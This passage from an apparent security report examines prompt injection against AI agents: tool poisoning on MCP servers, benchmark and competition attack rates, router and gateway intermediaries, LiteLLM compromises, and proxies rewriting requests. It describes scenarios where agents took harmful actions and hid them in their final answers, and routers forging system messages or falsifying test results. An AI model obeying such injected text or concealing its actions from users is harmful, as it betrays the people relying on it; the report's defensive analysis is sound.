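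Servers can also label their tools, for example as read-only, so that the agent can tell when to ask for confirmation. These labels are only hints. In March, the maintainers acknowledged on the official Model Context Protocol blog (2026) that a server can label a tool read-only and still delete files. They added that most agent software treats all installed servers as equally trusted. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to refuse a tool call.

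### Review and trust

Li and colleagues note that anyone can publish an MCP server without restriction, so users may install servers that no one has checked. Automated checks catch only some attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner from the recommended checks on descriptions, and it rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios, along with 7.2% of 125 harmless descriptions. Forceful wording is a poor sign of malice because honest developers also write emphatic instructions about when to use their tools.

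It is hard to say how many servers deliberately supply false descriptions or results. In July 2026, *Exposed by Design* (2026) audited 414 MCP servers on the public internet and recorded tool-poisoning findings for 47 of them, but a finding does not establish that the server's author meant harm. A list of reviewed servers also soon goes out of date. Of the 464 servers that one search confirmed, 193 were missing from another search three days later.

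Nobody has clearly accepted responsibility for the problem. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four vendors, who rejected all of them. Microsoft leaves much of the work to the organisation that uses the agent. It recommends that the organisation keep a list of approved servers, name an owner for each outside server, review a changed tool description as carefully as a changed system prompt, and limit what the agent may do without approval.

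An organisation that combines all these measures still has to trust the server's author. A signature identifies who published a description, and a pin shows that it has not changed since approval, but the description can be false from the start. The author can also change the program behind an unchanged description. Results differ from one call to the next, so nobody can approve them in advance. A search server that has worked properly for a year can still return a false error message.

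## How often injected content succeeds, in tests and on the open web

The attack success rates given so far range from 0.4%, for Claude Fable 5 facing poisoned tools, to 85%, for an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet and following README files with a malicious step. Newer models explain part of the gap, but the tests also differed in their tasks, the number of attempts allowed and what counted as a success.

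### What a test counts

A test scenario needs a task from the user, a task from the attacker and a place where the attacker can add text. In the programmer's case, the user's task is to fix the failing test, and the attacker's might be to send a password file to an outside server. The tester adds the attacker's text to the issue page, runs the agent and checks whether the file left the machine.

The attack success rate can be the share of attempts that worked or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts in each of ten scenarios, and 50 of the 1,000 succeed. The rate per attempt is 5%, but the rate per scenario is 10% if all 50 successes fell in one scenario and 100% if each scenario had five.

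AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, is an early example of this design. It gives an agent simulated tools for everyday jobs such as email and banking, and pairs users' tasks with attackers' tasks placed in the tools' output. It also scores whether the agent finished the user's task, because an agent that ignored every tool result would never obey an injection but would be useless. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares AgentDojo with later benchmarks. AgentDojo does not cover coding agents or agents that operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard, and it does not check whether the agent conceals the attack from the user.

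Benchmarks like this become less useful over time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published with the model in July, reports that Claude models now score at or near the maximum on most public injection benchmarks. A perfect score on a fixed list of attacks may only mean that the model resists those attacks. An adaptive attacker changes the text after each failure, and Dziemian and colleagues cite experiments in which such attackers easily got past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%.

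### The Gray Swan competition

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran a public competition with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several model developers. The prizes totalled $40,000. Participants wrote injections for 13 models in 41 scenarios, of which 18 involved ordinary tools, 15 coding and 8 operating a screen.

In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls a marketing email in the inbox and wants the agent to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. An attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user a final answer that did not reveal it. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a second judge scored the answer against written criteria. Success is harder under these rules than in tests that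 count only the action, so the competition's rates will look low by comparison.

The 464 participants made 271,588 unique attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a model's capability and its robustness.

The success rate depends heavily on whether it is measured against all attempts or only those submitted for judging. Participants could read the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit an attack, and they submitted only 67,634, of which 12.8% succeeded. This rate excludes most of the attempts that participants could see had failed, while the lower rate counts every failure, including beginners' experiments.

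The rules favoured the attacker. Participants saw the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. A stranger commenting on the programmer's issue page would know neither. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, not an estimate of how often real attacks work. The bound does not cover an attacker who can post a second comment after seeing how the agent reacted to the first.

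Dziemian and colleagues also identified attack strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against several families of models. An attacker who cannot test injected text on the target can therefore develop it on another model, though it may not work on the target.

### The 28-scenario benchmark

The same partners then built a benchmark from a further round of attacks. It has 28 new scenarios, all aimed at harm that is hard to undo, such as leaking private data, deleting files or moving money. It includes 1,130 of the participants' attacks that transferred well between models, or about 40 per scenario. Participants adapted these attacks to the models they were attacking, but the benchmark replays them unchanged against any later model.

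Anthropic reports how often an attacker who draws on these attacks would succeed within 15 attempts:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 43.9% |

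Anthropic published this comparison of its own models with its competitors'. It ran the Claude models without extra safeguards and the other models through their public services, which may include such safeguards. Any effect of this difference would have put Claude at a disadvantage. Anthropic also warns against comparing the Gemini 3.1 Pro result directly with the others, because participants had attacked that model when they wrote the texts.

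The results may also be biased in the other direction, which is harder to assess. After the first competition, Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models to help make them more robust. The 28 scenarios are new, but a developer that trained on the earlier attacks may have prepared its models for attacks written in the same style.

### Adaptive tests in the Opus 5 card

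Anthropic also tested its models against attackers who had optimised their texts on the test scenarios. For coding and screen use, it used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves through search, reinforcement learning and human guidance. Professional testers wrote the attacks for the browser tests. The table gives results for models that reason before answering ("with thinking"). Each cell shows the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios with at least one success.

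| Test | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03%, 23 of 40 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| Screen use | 200 | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 31.5%, 81 of 129 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |

Attack success rates are much lower for Opus 5 than for Opus 4.8 in every row. But in the coding test, Shade had practised on an earlier set of models before Anthropic ran it against the newest ones, so some of the improvement may reflect attacks that fitted the older models better. An attacker who practised on Opus 5 might achieve a success rate above 0.56%.

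The zero in the browser row is due more to the safeguards than to the model. The safeguards, which Anthropic combines in a setting called auto mode, check incoming tool results and outgoing tool calls. With auto mode on, Opus 4.8 had already let through only one of 1,290 attempts. Claude Mythos 5 failed in 71 of the 129 browser scenarios without safeguards and in none with auto mode on. Sonnet 5, a smaller model, failed in only nine without safeguards.

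Safeguards made less difference in an earlier browser test, in which Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment. The success rate was 8.0% against Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with the safeguards of the time and 1.4% with improved ones. Anthropic counted only attacks that the model encountered, so text it never opened could not lower the rate.

The Opus 5 card compares the bare model with Anthropic's strongest settings and omits the setting in between. Claude Cowork, the product used in the browser test, always checks incoming tool results, but a user may not have auto mode switched on. That user's risk is presumably between 3.70% and zero. Anthropic also doesn't report how many of the users' tasks the agent completed under attack, which AgentDojo also measured.

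### What the other cards add

OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find prompt injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes results that OpenAI added to the GPT-5.6 card on 3 August. Direct attacks by GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time. Indirect attacks succeeded much more often, at rates of 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna.

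These figures rank the three models in the opposite order from the Gray Swan benchmark, where Sol was the hardest to attack and Luna by far the easiest. The tests differ in their scenarios, attackers and number of attempts, and any of these could explain the reversal. The three models are less than one percentage point apart in OpenAI's tests, so their order there may not mean much.

For Google's and Meta's models, the rates above come from the competition and from Anthropic's card. Smaller developers have begun to use the same outside testers. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanied the company's first open-weight model in November, covers Gray Swan's Shade test, its indirect-injection arena and a public bug bounty. Shared tests make results easier to compare, but if Gray Swan's scenarios miss a kind of attack, several developers will miss it.

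Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. The launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), makes the stronger claim that it is more resistant. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reported in October that Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model meant for quick and repetitive work, had improved too. Anthropic tested for injection again in the November card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

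### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker who can try many times will succeed more often than one who can try once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and no attempt affects any other, then the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

On the Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate against Opus 5 was 2.0% after 15 attempts, which works out to about 0.135% per attempt under the formula. Anthropic measured the single-attempt rate directly at 0.2%, which would give about 3.0% after 15 attempts. Rounding does not explain the difference, because even 0.15%, the lowest rate that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%.

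Other models show larger differences. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for Opus 4.5 on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. VentureBeat reports figures from the February 2026 card for Opus 4.6 operating a screen without safeguards.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured | Predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
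| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.6, screen use | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | nearly 100% |

The measured rate is always lower than the formula's prediction. For Opus 4.6, the formula gives 78.6% after eight attempts, whereas the real attacker needed up to 200 to reach that rate.

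The reason is that some scenarios are more vulnerable than others. Suppose an attempt succeeds 20% of the time in half of all scenarios and never in the other half, so the average success rate for a single attempt is 10%. After 200 attempts at each scenario, the attacker will almost certainly have broken every vulnerable one, but the success rate can't exceed 50%. Applying the formula to the 10% average would predict nearly 100%. Whenever the chance of success varies between scenarios, applying the formula to the average overstates the success rate after repeated attempts.

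In the Opus 5 card's screen test with thinking and without safeguards, 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. The attack worked in 7.5% of the 200 attempts in that scenario and failed in all 200 attempts in each of the others. If every attempt had the same 0.54% chance of success, we would have expected at least one success in about nine of the 14 scenarios.

Small numbers of scenarios also make the percentages less precise than they look. The Opus 4.6 rates of 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number in Anthropic's later screen test. If the rates do come from 14 scenarios, a different result in one scenario would change the rate by about seven percentage points.

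Success rates also depend on the task. Injections often succeeded against Opus 4.6 when it was operating a screen, but VentureBeat reports that it resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. A single robustness figure for a model would hide that difference.

An attacker who learns from failures should, in principle, succeed more often on later attempts. The competition gave participants instant feedback, yet Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts. The mix of participants and scenarios kept changing, though, so this does not show that individual attackers failed to improve.

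### Sightings on the open web

Hostile text on a website proves that someone planted it, but not that an agent read it, let alone obeyed it. The cryptocurrency pages that Zscaler found are evidence of planting, and the tool-poisoning findings on public MCP servers are less certain evidence of it. Because planting text takes so little effort, the number of such pages could grow quickly without any growth in losses.

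Microsoft's report on tool poisoning goes further by describing attempted attacks on companies, but outsiders cannot tell from it how many succeeded or what they cost.

Confirmed harm is harder to find. Microsoft knew of none from EchoLeak, and the GitHub and WhatsApp leaks were researchers' demonstrations. These cases show that a widely used product could leak private data under realistic conditions, which is a good reason to fix it, but none is a confirmed case of harm.

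The small number of confirmed cases is only weak evidence of safety, because a successful injection may leave nothing for the user to notice. In thousands of attacks in the Gray Swan competition, the agent gave an answer that hid what it had done. The user could in principle have found the harmful action in the log of tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues note that these logs are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. The victim's employer may also miss the attack, as with ShadowLeak.

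### What a near-zero rate means at scale

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the result of zero in 129 scenarios alongside OpenAI's admission, the previous December, that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The two are compatible because, even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the situations a browser agent meets, a result of zero would still allow a true failure rate of up to 2.3% of scenarios at 95% confidence. Counting all 1,290 attempts separately would lower that limit to 0.23%, but the screen test showed that attempts within one scenario are too alike to count separately.

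Anthropic chose environments in which the agent would always see the attack, so the scenarios were not a random sample. This makes the test harsher than ordinary browsing, where the agent will miss many planted texts. But the test cannot cover attacks that no one had thought of when the testers wrote it.

Estimating the number of victims also requires knowing how often agents encounter planted instructions. If 0.2% of encounters succeeded, as in a single attempt on Opus 5, a million encounters in a year would lead to an expected 2,000 successful attacks, while a thousand would lead to two. TechRepublic similarly cautions that OpenAI's percentages measure successful attempts in test environments, not the probability of a breach in a working product.

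Successful injections are also likely to cluster. Anthropic notes that one text on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it. Because millions of people use the same few models, a text that works against one model may work for a large share of its users until the provider blocks it, though most texts that fail will fail for all of them. An average success rate of 0.2% could therefore reflect a long period with few successes followed by a week with many.

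Attackers can also choose where to try. The average for the Opus 5 screen test gave each of the 14 scenarios equal weight, but an attacker who knew about the weak one would have succeeded 7.5% of the time, which is 14 times the average. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and Anthropic points out that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

The acceptable success rate for injections depends on what the agent can do. An adaptive attacker succeeded 1% of the time against an earlier Anthropic browser agent, a rate that PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as a meaningful risk. That rate may be tolerable for an agent that summarises public news, but a company would be unwise to accept it for an agent that can approve payments without limiting what the agent can do if it is fooled.

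Each of these rates is for a particular model with particular safeguards. The programmer in the running example might use the same model in a different agent, without Anthropic's auto mode. A programmer who connects through a router also has to rely on the router's report of which model is answering.

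## How an intermediary comes to read and control the traffic

A router can misreport what the model said because the agent never connects to the provider directly. The agent has an encrypted connection to the router, and the router has a separate one to the provider, so the router holds the unencrypted text in between.

### Permission to read the traffic

Routers have practical reasons for reading the traffic, such as counting tokens for billing. A router may also convert requests from one provider's format to another's, reuse stored answers, or switch to a second model when the first is unavailable (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *What the Middleman Delivers*). *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that if everything between the agent and the provider were encrypted, the router could no longer read the fields it needs to forward a request.

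To read the same traffic, an attacker on the programmer's Wi-Fi network would have to break the encryption, forge a certificate or hijack the route. The router's operator doesn't have to do any of this, because the programmer entered the router's address in the agent's settings.

Luo and colleagues point out that a programmer who chooses a router agrees to let it read the traffic, but not to let it change the commands that the agent runs. The agent can't enforce this limit, since it treats a reply from the router exactly like one from the provider. They therefore regard the weakness as part of the design, present even when the router is honest, and say that stricter vetting of routers won't remove it.

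Vetting can still lower the risk, because a router's operator may have a name and a contract with the customer, while a network attacker is usually anonymous. In *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, a detailed account of Liu and colleagues' study, Crosley (2026) advises people to trust an operator only if they have an outside basis for doing so, such as a known team or a jurisdiction where they could enforce their rights. Crosley does not count marketplace reviews as such a basis.

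### Why people use routers, and how many do

People use API routers for their price and convenience. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* also mentions fallback, which lets an agent keep working when one provider fails. Some people have little choice but to use a router, and routers are especially common in places where providers restrict access, charge more than people can pay or impose tight quotas. Some routers also accept forms of payment that the provider does not.

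Companies often run their own router, usually called a gateway. It holds the provider keys so that employees don't have to, sets a budget for each team, and logs every request.

Liu and colleagues use "router" for all of these intermediaries, from cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock to OpenRouter, a well-known commercial router, and resellers on the Chinese marketplace Taobao. A company that already keeps its data with Amazon probably adds little risk by reaching models through Bedrock. Buying access from an unknown reseller probably adds more, although the agent's settings look much the same in both cases.

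Luo and colleagues surveyed how many agents support routers, not how many use them. They looked at the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter and found 25 for which a custom address made sense. Of those, 23 (92%) accepted either the user's own credentials or a custom address. This supports a narrower claim than the one in their abstract, that roughly 88% of mainstream agents use a configuration in which traffic passes through a relay. The sample was also drawn from a router's own customers, so it is weak evidence about people who connect directly.

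Figures for router software suggest wide use but are hard to interpret. New API, the router template, has more than 40,000 stars on GitHub, which users give to projects they like or want to follow. For LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* gives three million downloads a day in March. Palmer (2026), in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*, gives almost 100,000 a month in October. The lower figure can't cover all downloads, since Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that a single release drew about 49,000 in roughly two hours that same month. Neither figure is a count of users, because automated build systems may download the same package many times a day.

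### Dishonest operators, hidden routers and changed settings

An operator may be dishonest from the start, and Liu and colleagues found some routers inserting malicious code. An honest operator may also buy its access from a dishonest supplier.

Crosley gives an example from Liu and colleagues' paper. A developer buys access from a reseller on Taobao. The reseller gets it from a larger aggregator, which goes through OpenRouter, and OpenRouter passes the request to the company hosting the model. Each of them can read and change the traffic, but the developer chose only the reseller. Wu and colleagues note that if something is wrong with the reply, the developer may be unable to tell which intermediary caused it.

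Liu and colleagues also showed that traffic can end up on a router its users never chose. They set up decoy relays with weak passwords or known vulnerabilities, and other people's routers eventually began sending traffic through them. The decoys handled about two billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without asking for approval, so a command altered by a relay would have run immediately.

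A change to the agent's settings can have the same effect. Xie and colleagues note that an unmodified agent can switch providers through a single setting, the address it sends requests to. This makes routers easy to adopt, but it also lets anyone who can edit the setting put their own server in the path. The change could come from malware or a shared team configuration file. The new server then receives the programmer's key, and the agent may seem to work normally because the server can forward requests to the real provider.

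### LiteLLM's first compromise

An organisation can avoid outside operators by hosting its own gateway. Many use LiteLLM, which gives applications one interface to more than 100 model providers. In 2026, attackers twice inserted malicious code into LiteLLM's releases, and they also broke into gateways that organisations were already running.

On 24 March, attackers uploaded the first compromised releases of LiteLLM, versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, traces the upload to a publishing token that leaked through Trivy, a security scanner LiteLLM used when preparing releases. The malicious versions searched a machine for passwords, cloud keys and other secrets and sent them to the attackers.

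LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the versions were available for about 40 minutes, while Sonatype says at least two hours. LiteLLM warned anyone who had installed or upgraded the software with Python's standard installer within a window of more than five hours. People who ran the official Docker image, a ready-to-run package of the gateway, were safe because the image specified exact versions of its components. LiteLLM had released a clean version, 1.83.0, by 30 March, and said its new release process had stronger security checks.

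*LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in August that the malicious releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. Liu and colleagues present the March compromise as an example of tampering with tool calls at scale, since attackers who control a gateway's software can change anything that passes through it. But LiteLLM and OSV describe malware that stole credentials, and neither reports that it altered a tool call.

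### A year of vulnerabilities

Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes three flaws in the gateway itself that an ordinary user could combine to become an administrator and then take control of the server. Their combined severity is 9.9 out of 10. The attacker could read every conversation and the stored provider keys. In a demonstration, the researchers replaced a model's reply with a command that Claude Code ran on a developer's machine. They reported the flaws in February, and LiteLLM finished fixing them on 25 April.

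Two more sets of flaws gave account holders similar power. In October, Palmer reported a warning from the security company Check Point that any account holder could take over an outdated gateway. Crosley describes a separate flaw that let a user redirect one of the gateway's outgoing requests, so that the gateway sent its provider keys to a server the user chose.

| Flaw | Who could use it | Effect | Fixed in version |
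|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42271 | Account holders, or anyone in some setups | Running commands on the server | 1.83.7 |
| Two flaws reported by Check Point | Any account holder | Taking over the gateway or exposing provider keys | 1.83.9 |
| Three flaws reported by Obsidian Security | Any account holder | Becoming an administrator and running code on the server | 1.83.14-stable |
| CVE-2026-84377 | Any account holder | Sending provider keys to another server | 1.88.6 to 1.96.2, depending on the release line |

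Upgrading LiteLLM only as far as versions 1.83.7 to 1.83.13 fixed the first flaw in the table but left organisations open to Obsidian's attack, according to Daily Security Review's *Obsidian Finds CVSS 9.9 Attack Chain in LiteLLM AI Gateway*. Crosley adds that every final release before 9 August contained the last flaw in the table.

Many gateways also run old versions or have careless settings. When Check Point published its warning on 13 October, a stable release from April already contained both fixes. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026) reports that the cloud security company Wiz found nearly one in ten LiteLLM gateways on the public internet still accepted the default key, which lets an attacker in without a software flaw.

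### What intruders did with the gateways

Attackers were already breaking into these gateways. In July, SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026) described a LiteLLM server that intruders had used to mine cryptocurrency. Wiz set up decoy servers and recorded live attacks on LiteLLM and MCP servers, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026).

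In August, Microsoft (2026) gave the most detailed account of such a break-in. The intruders collected provider keys and a database password from the running gateway. They then installed mining software, used the password to copy the gateway's model settings and the keys it had issued to its users, and left themselves a way back in. Microsoft thinks they probably got in through the first flaw in the table, combined with a flaw in a web framework that let them skip the login.

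Microsoft does not report that the intruders changed any traffic. They took keys and computing power, which are easy to turn into money. Control of a gateway would also have let them send commands to every agent behind it. The published break-ins are good evidence that attackers gain control of gateways, but weak evidence of how often they use that control against agents.

Microsoft recommends protecting a gateway as carefully as an organisation's most sensitive store of secrets. The gateway's management pages should not be reachable from the internet, each team should have its own key with a spending limit, and the organisation should replace any credentials that a break-in may have exposed.

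### The October compromise

On 21 October, eight days after Check Point's warning, attackers published another malicious LiteLLM release. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces it to 27 May, when the company accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. Staff removed the file and noted that the key needed revoking, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October an attacker used the key to obtain an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, which gave the attacker control of all its repositories.

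In March the attackers had bypassed LiteLLM's release process, but this time they used it. A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office. LiteLLM had relaxed that rule earlier in the week to publish fixes faster, and the attackers approved the release with stolen tokens. Wang adds that they could have removed the rule anyway with the owner's token.

The official process then built and signed version 1.107.0, so a valid signature offered no protection. It also published the malicious version as ready-to-run images, a format whose users had been safe in March. LiteLLM noticed after about 80 minutes and removed the last images two hours and 40 minutes after publication.

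This was the release with 49,000 downloads. The malware ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even if the program had nothing to do with LiteLLM. Martin reports that within about four and a half hours the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

An organisation that hosts its own gateway no longer has to trust a reseller, but it has to trust the gateway's developers and install their fixes promptly. Upgrading promptly can also be risky. Pinning an exact version protected people in March, but the flaws in the table required frequent upgrades, and anyone who upgraded on the morning of 21 October could have installed the malware.

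### Other places on the path

Many companies inspect encrypted traffic as it leaves their networks, usually to catch malware or stop leaks of confidential data. The company installs its own root certificate on employees' computers, which then accept the certificates that its proxy creates for outside websites. As with a router, one TLS connection runs to the proxy and another runs from the proxy to the provider, but here the employee didn't choose the proxy and may not know it is there.

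Connections to tools can be even less secure. A tool server on the programmer's own computer may not use the network at all, but if the agent reaches a remote server over plain HTTP, the traffic is unencrypted. Anyone on the path can then read the agent's requests to that tool and alter the results. They cannot read the agent's separate, encrypted conversation with the model, but the altered results will become part of it.

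A browser decrypts a chat page to display it, and an extension with access to the page can read or change its text. In 2025 the browser security company LayerX demonstrated this against ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. An extension can add instructions to the user's message before the browser encrypts it, so the provider receives them as the user's own words. A coding agent that runs outside the browser has no such page for an extension to change.

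## What a proxy can change in requests and responses

A browser extension can add a sentence to a chat message, but a router can rewrite the whole request, so that the model answers something the user never asked. The router can also rewrite the reply, and those changes reach the agent without passing through the model.

### The request sent and the request received

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VERIROUTER*, call the request that the client sends R_c and the request that the model receives R_m. In the programmer's case, the client is the coding agent. R_c is a list of messages, each with a role and some content:

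R_c = [(role 1, content 1), (role 2, content 2), …, (role N, content N)]

If the router forwards everything unchanged, R_m = R_c. There are often good reasons for a router to make changes, so Yao and colleagues define T(R_c), the set of rewritten versions that the router may send. A rewrite is legitimate if R_m belongs to T(R_c).

Some legitimate changes are purely technical, such as converting a request to another provider's format. Others add content, such as a system message, descriptions of extra tools, or passages retrieved from a document store. A company's gateway might, for example, add a standing rule against putting customers' names in code. If the gateway's users know about the rule, it is part of the service. Wu and colleagues warn that a relay whose answers differ from the provider's has not necessarily broken its terms, since the customer may have bought a service that includes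 disclosed additions.

The same access lets a router make changes that nobody agreed to, such as deleting one of the user's instructions, adding new ones, or altering a tool result. *AEX* (2026), which proposes signed records of what intermediaries do to requests and replies, also warns of routers that shorten the conversation without declaring it or change the settings that control how the model generates text. The operator's motive may be commercial. Yao and colleagues mention routers that insert sponsored content or favour models from affiliated companies.

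An illegitimate edit can look exactly like a legitimate one. Cutting old messages from a long conversation is a normal way to keep it under the model's maximum length, but the cut may remove an instruction that the user still relies on. *AEX* therefore rejects treating every change as either harmless or an attack. The first rule would miss abuse, and the second would reject the work of honest routers.

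Yao and colleagues have an independent auditor decide what belongs in T(R_c). The auditor reads the operator's private additions and approves them, and users rely on that approval without seeing the text. How the auditor should judge the additions is outside the paper's scope, so an operator could have formal permission to add something that a particular user would have refused.

Suppose the programmer's system prompt tells the model to ask before installing software, and the programmer has also asked it to leave the login code alone. The router could delete either instruction. It could also add a recommendation for a library whose maker pays the operator, or change the test output so that the failing test appears to pass. The programmer would not see these changes, because the agent displays and stores its own copy of the conversation, R_c, and only the router and the provider have R_m.

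### Why the model cannot tell

The model receives only R_m and has nothing to compare it with. It also cannot recover the original role labels, because each label is part of the message and whoever rewrites the message can choose the label. If the router adds text under the system role, a model that respects the ranking of roles will follow the router's operator over the programmer.

Most of the low attack success rates for recent models are therefore weak evidence about this threat, because they come from tests that put hostile text in web pages, emails, files and other tool results, which a well-trained model has good reason to distrust. Where the text appears matters a great deal. In MCP Security Bench, GPT-5 resisted false tool results far better than poisoned tool descriptions.

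The role-confusion experiments by Ye and colleagues exposed a different weakness, where the model gave too little weight to correct labels. When a router adds a system message, the label is false, and the model may give it exactly the weight its developers intended. Better training on roles would make the model more likely to follow the forged message.

A deletion leaves the model even less evidence of tampering. If the router removes the programmer's request to leave the login code alone, the model has no way of knowing about it.

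Developers also train models to refuse some harmful requests no matter who makes them, so a model may still refuse a plainly destructive request from a router. But installing a library or editing a login page is ordinary work for a coding agent, so the model would be unlikely to refuse a request to do either.

### Experiments with rewritten requests

*Injecting Falsehoods* (Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2025) measured how easily an intermediary could make a model give wrong answers to questions it could otherwise answer correctly. The attacker could add text to the user's question but could not see or change the reply, which is closer to what a browser extension can do than what a router can.

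The experiment used 1,000 questions from each of three public sets of factual questions, keeping for each model only those it answered correctly. Each question then received one of three additions: an instruction to answer wrongly, a false statement about the subject, or a statement about something unrelated. The model answered each altered question ten times, and its most common answer was judged. The table gives the share of wrong answers, averaged over the three sets.

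| Added text | All seven models | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to answer wrongly | 55.3% | 41.8% | 85.3% |
| False statement about the subject | 42.9% | 17.2% | 30.3% |
| Unrelated statement | 26.3% | 17.4% | 17.7% |

GPT-4o made no more errors when given a false statement about the subject than when given an unrelated one, so most of the falsehoods probably did not mislead it. Some of the errors may also come from the set-up. The researchers selected the questions with the models' random variation switched off, but ran the attacks with it on and told the models to answer in one to three words.

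The instruction to answer wrongly is the most informative case. It arrived inside the user's message, so a model that complied was doing what its user had apparently asked. Fastowski and colleagues hypothesize that GPT-4o-mini did so badly because it follows instructions well, and that the two Mistral models in the test did better because they follow instructions less closely. If they are right, making a model better at following instructions will not make it safer against this attack.

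All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates are out of date. Newer models still have the same problem because they have no better way to identify who wrote the added sentence.

Fastowski and colleagues also tried to detect altered questions from the model's uncertainty about each word of its answer. Detectors trained on a single kind of added text ranked an altered question above an unaltered one 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the kind. A detector meant to catch all three kinds did so 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures may be too high, because the unaltered examples included only questions that the model had answered correctly. The detectors may partly have learned to recognise wrong answers.

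A change to the system prompt can affect a whole session or every user of an application, because the system prompt accompanies every request, whereas an addition to one question may not affect the next. Guo and Cai (2025), in *System Prompt Poisoning*, tested such changes with four models on tasks that included maths and coding, and performance fell in every scenario and with every strategy they tried. The results do not show how often an attacker could use a poisoned system prompt to get an agent to run a chosen command, and the models are again from an earlier generation.

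A router would have to change the system prompt in every request, because an agent such as Codex sends its own unaltered copy each time. Someone who edits the stored copy of the prompt has to do it only once.

Luo and colleagues tested five models that were current in the spring of 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. One test used Agent Security Bench (ASB), which gives agents tasks in ten professional roles. When a relay rewrote the request, the agents took the attacker's action in 98.9% of tasks, and the rate was at least 96.2% for every model. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most resistant to direct prompt injection, which succeeded 20.6% of the time, but rewriting the request succeeded against it every time.

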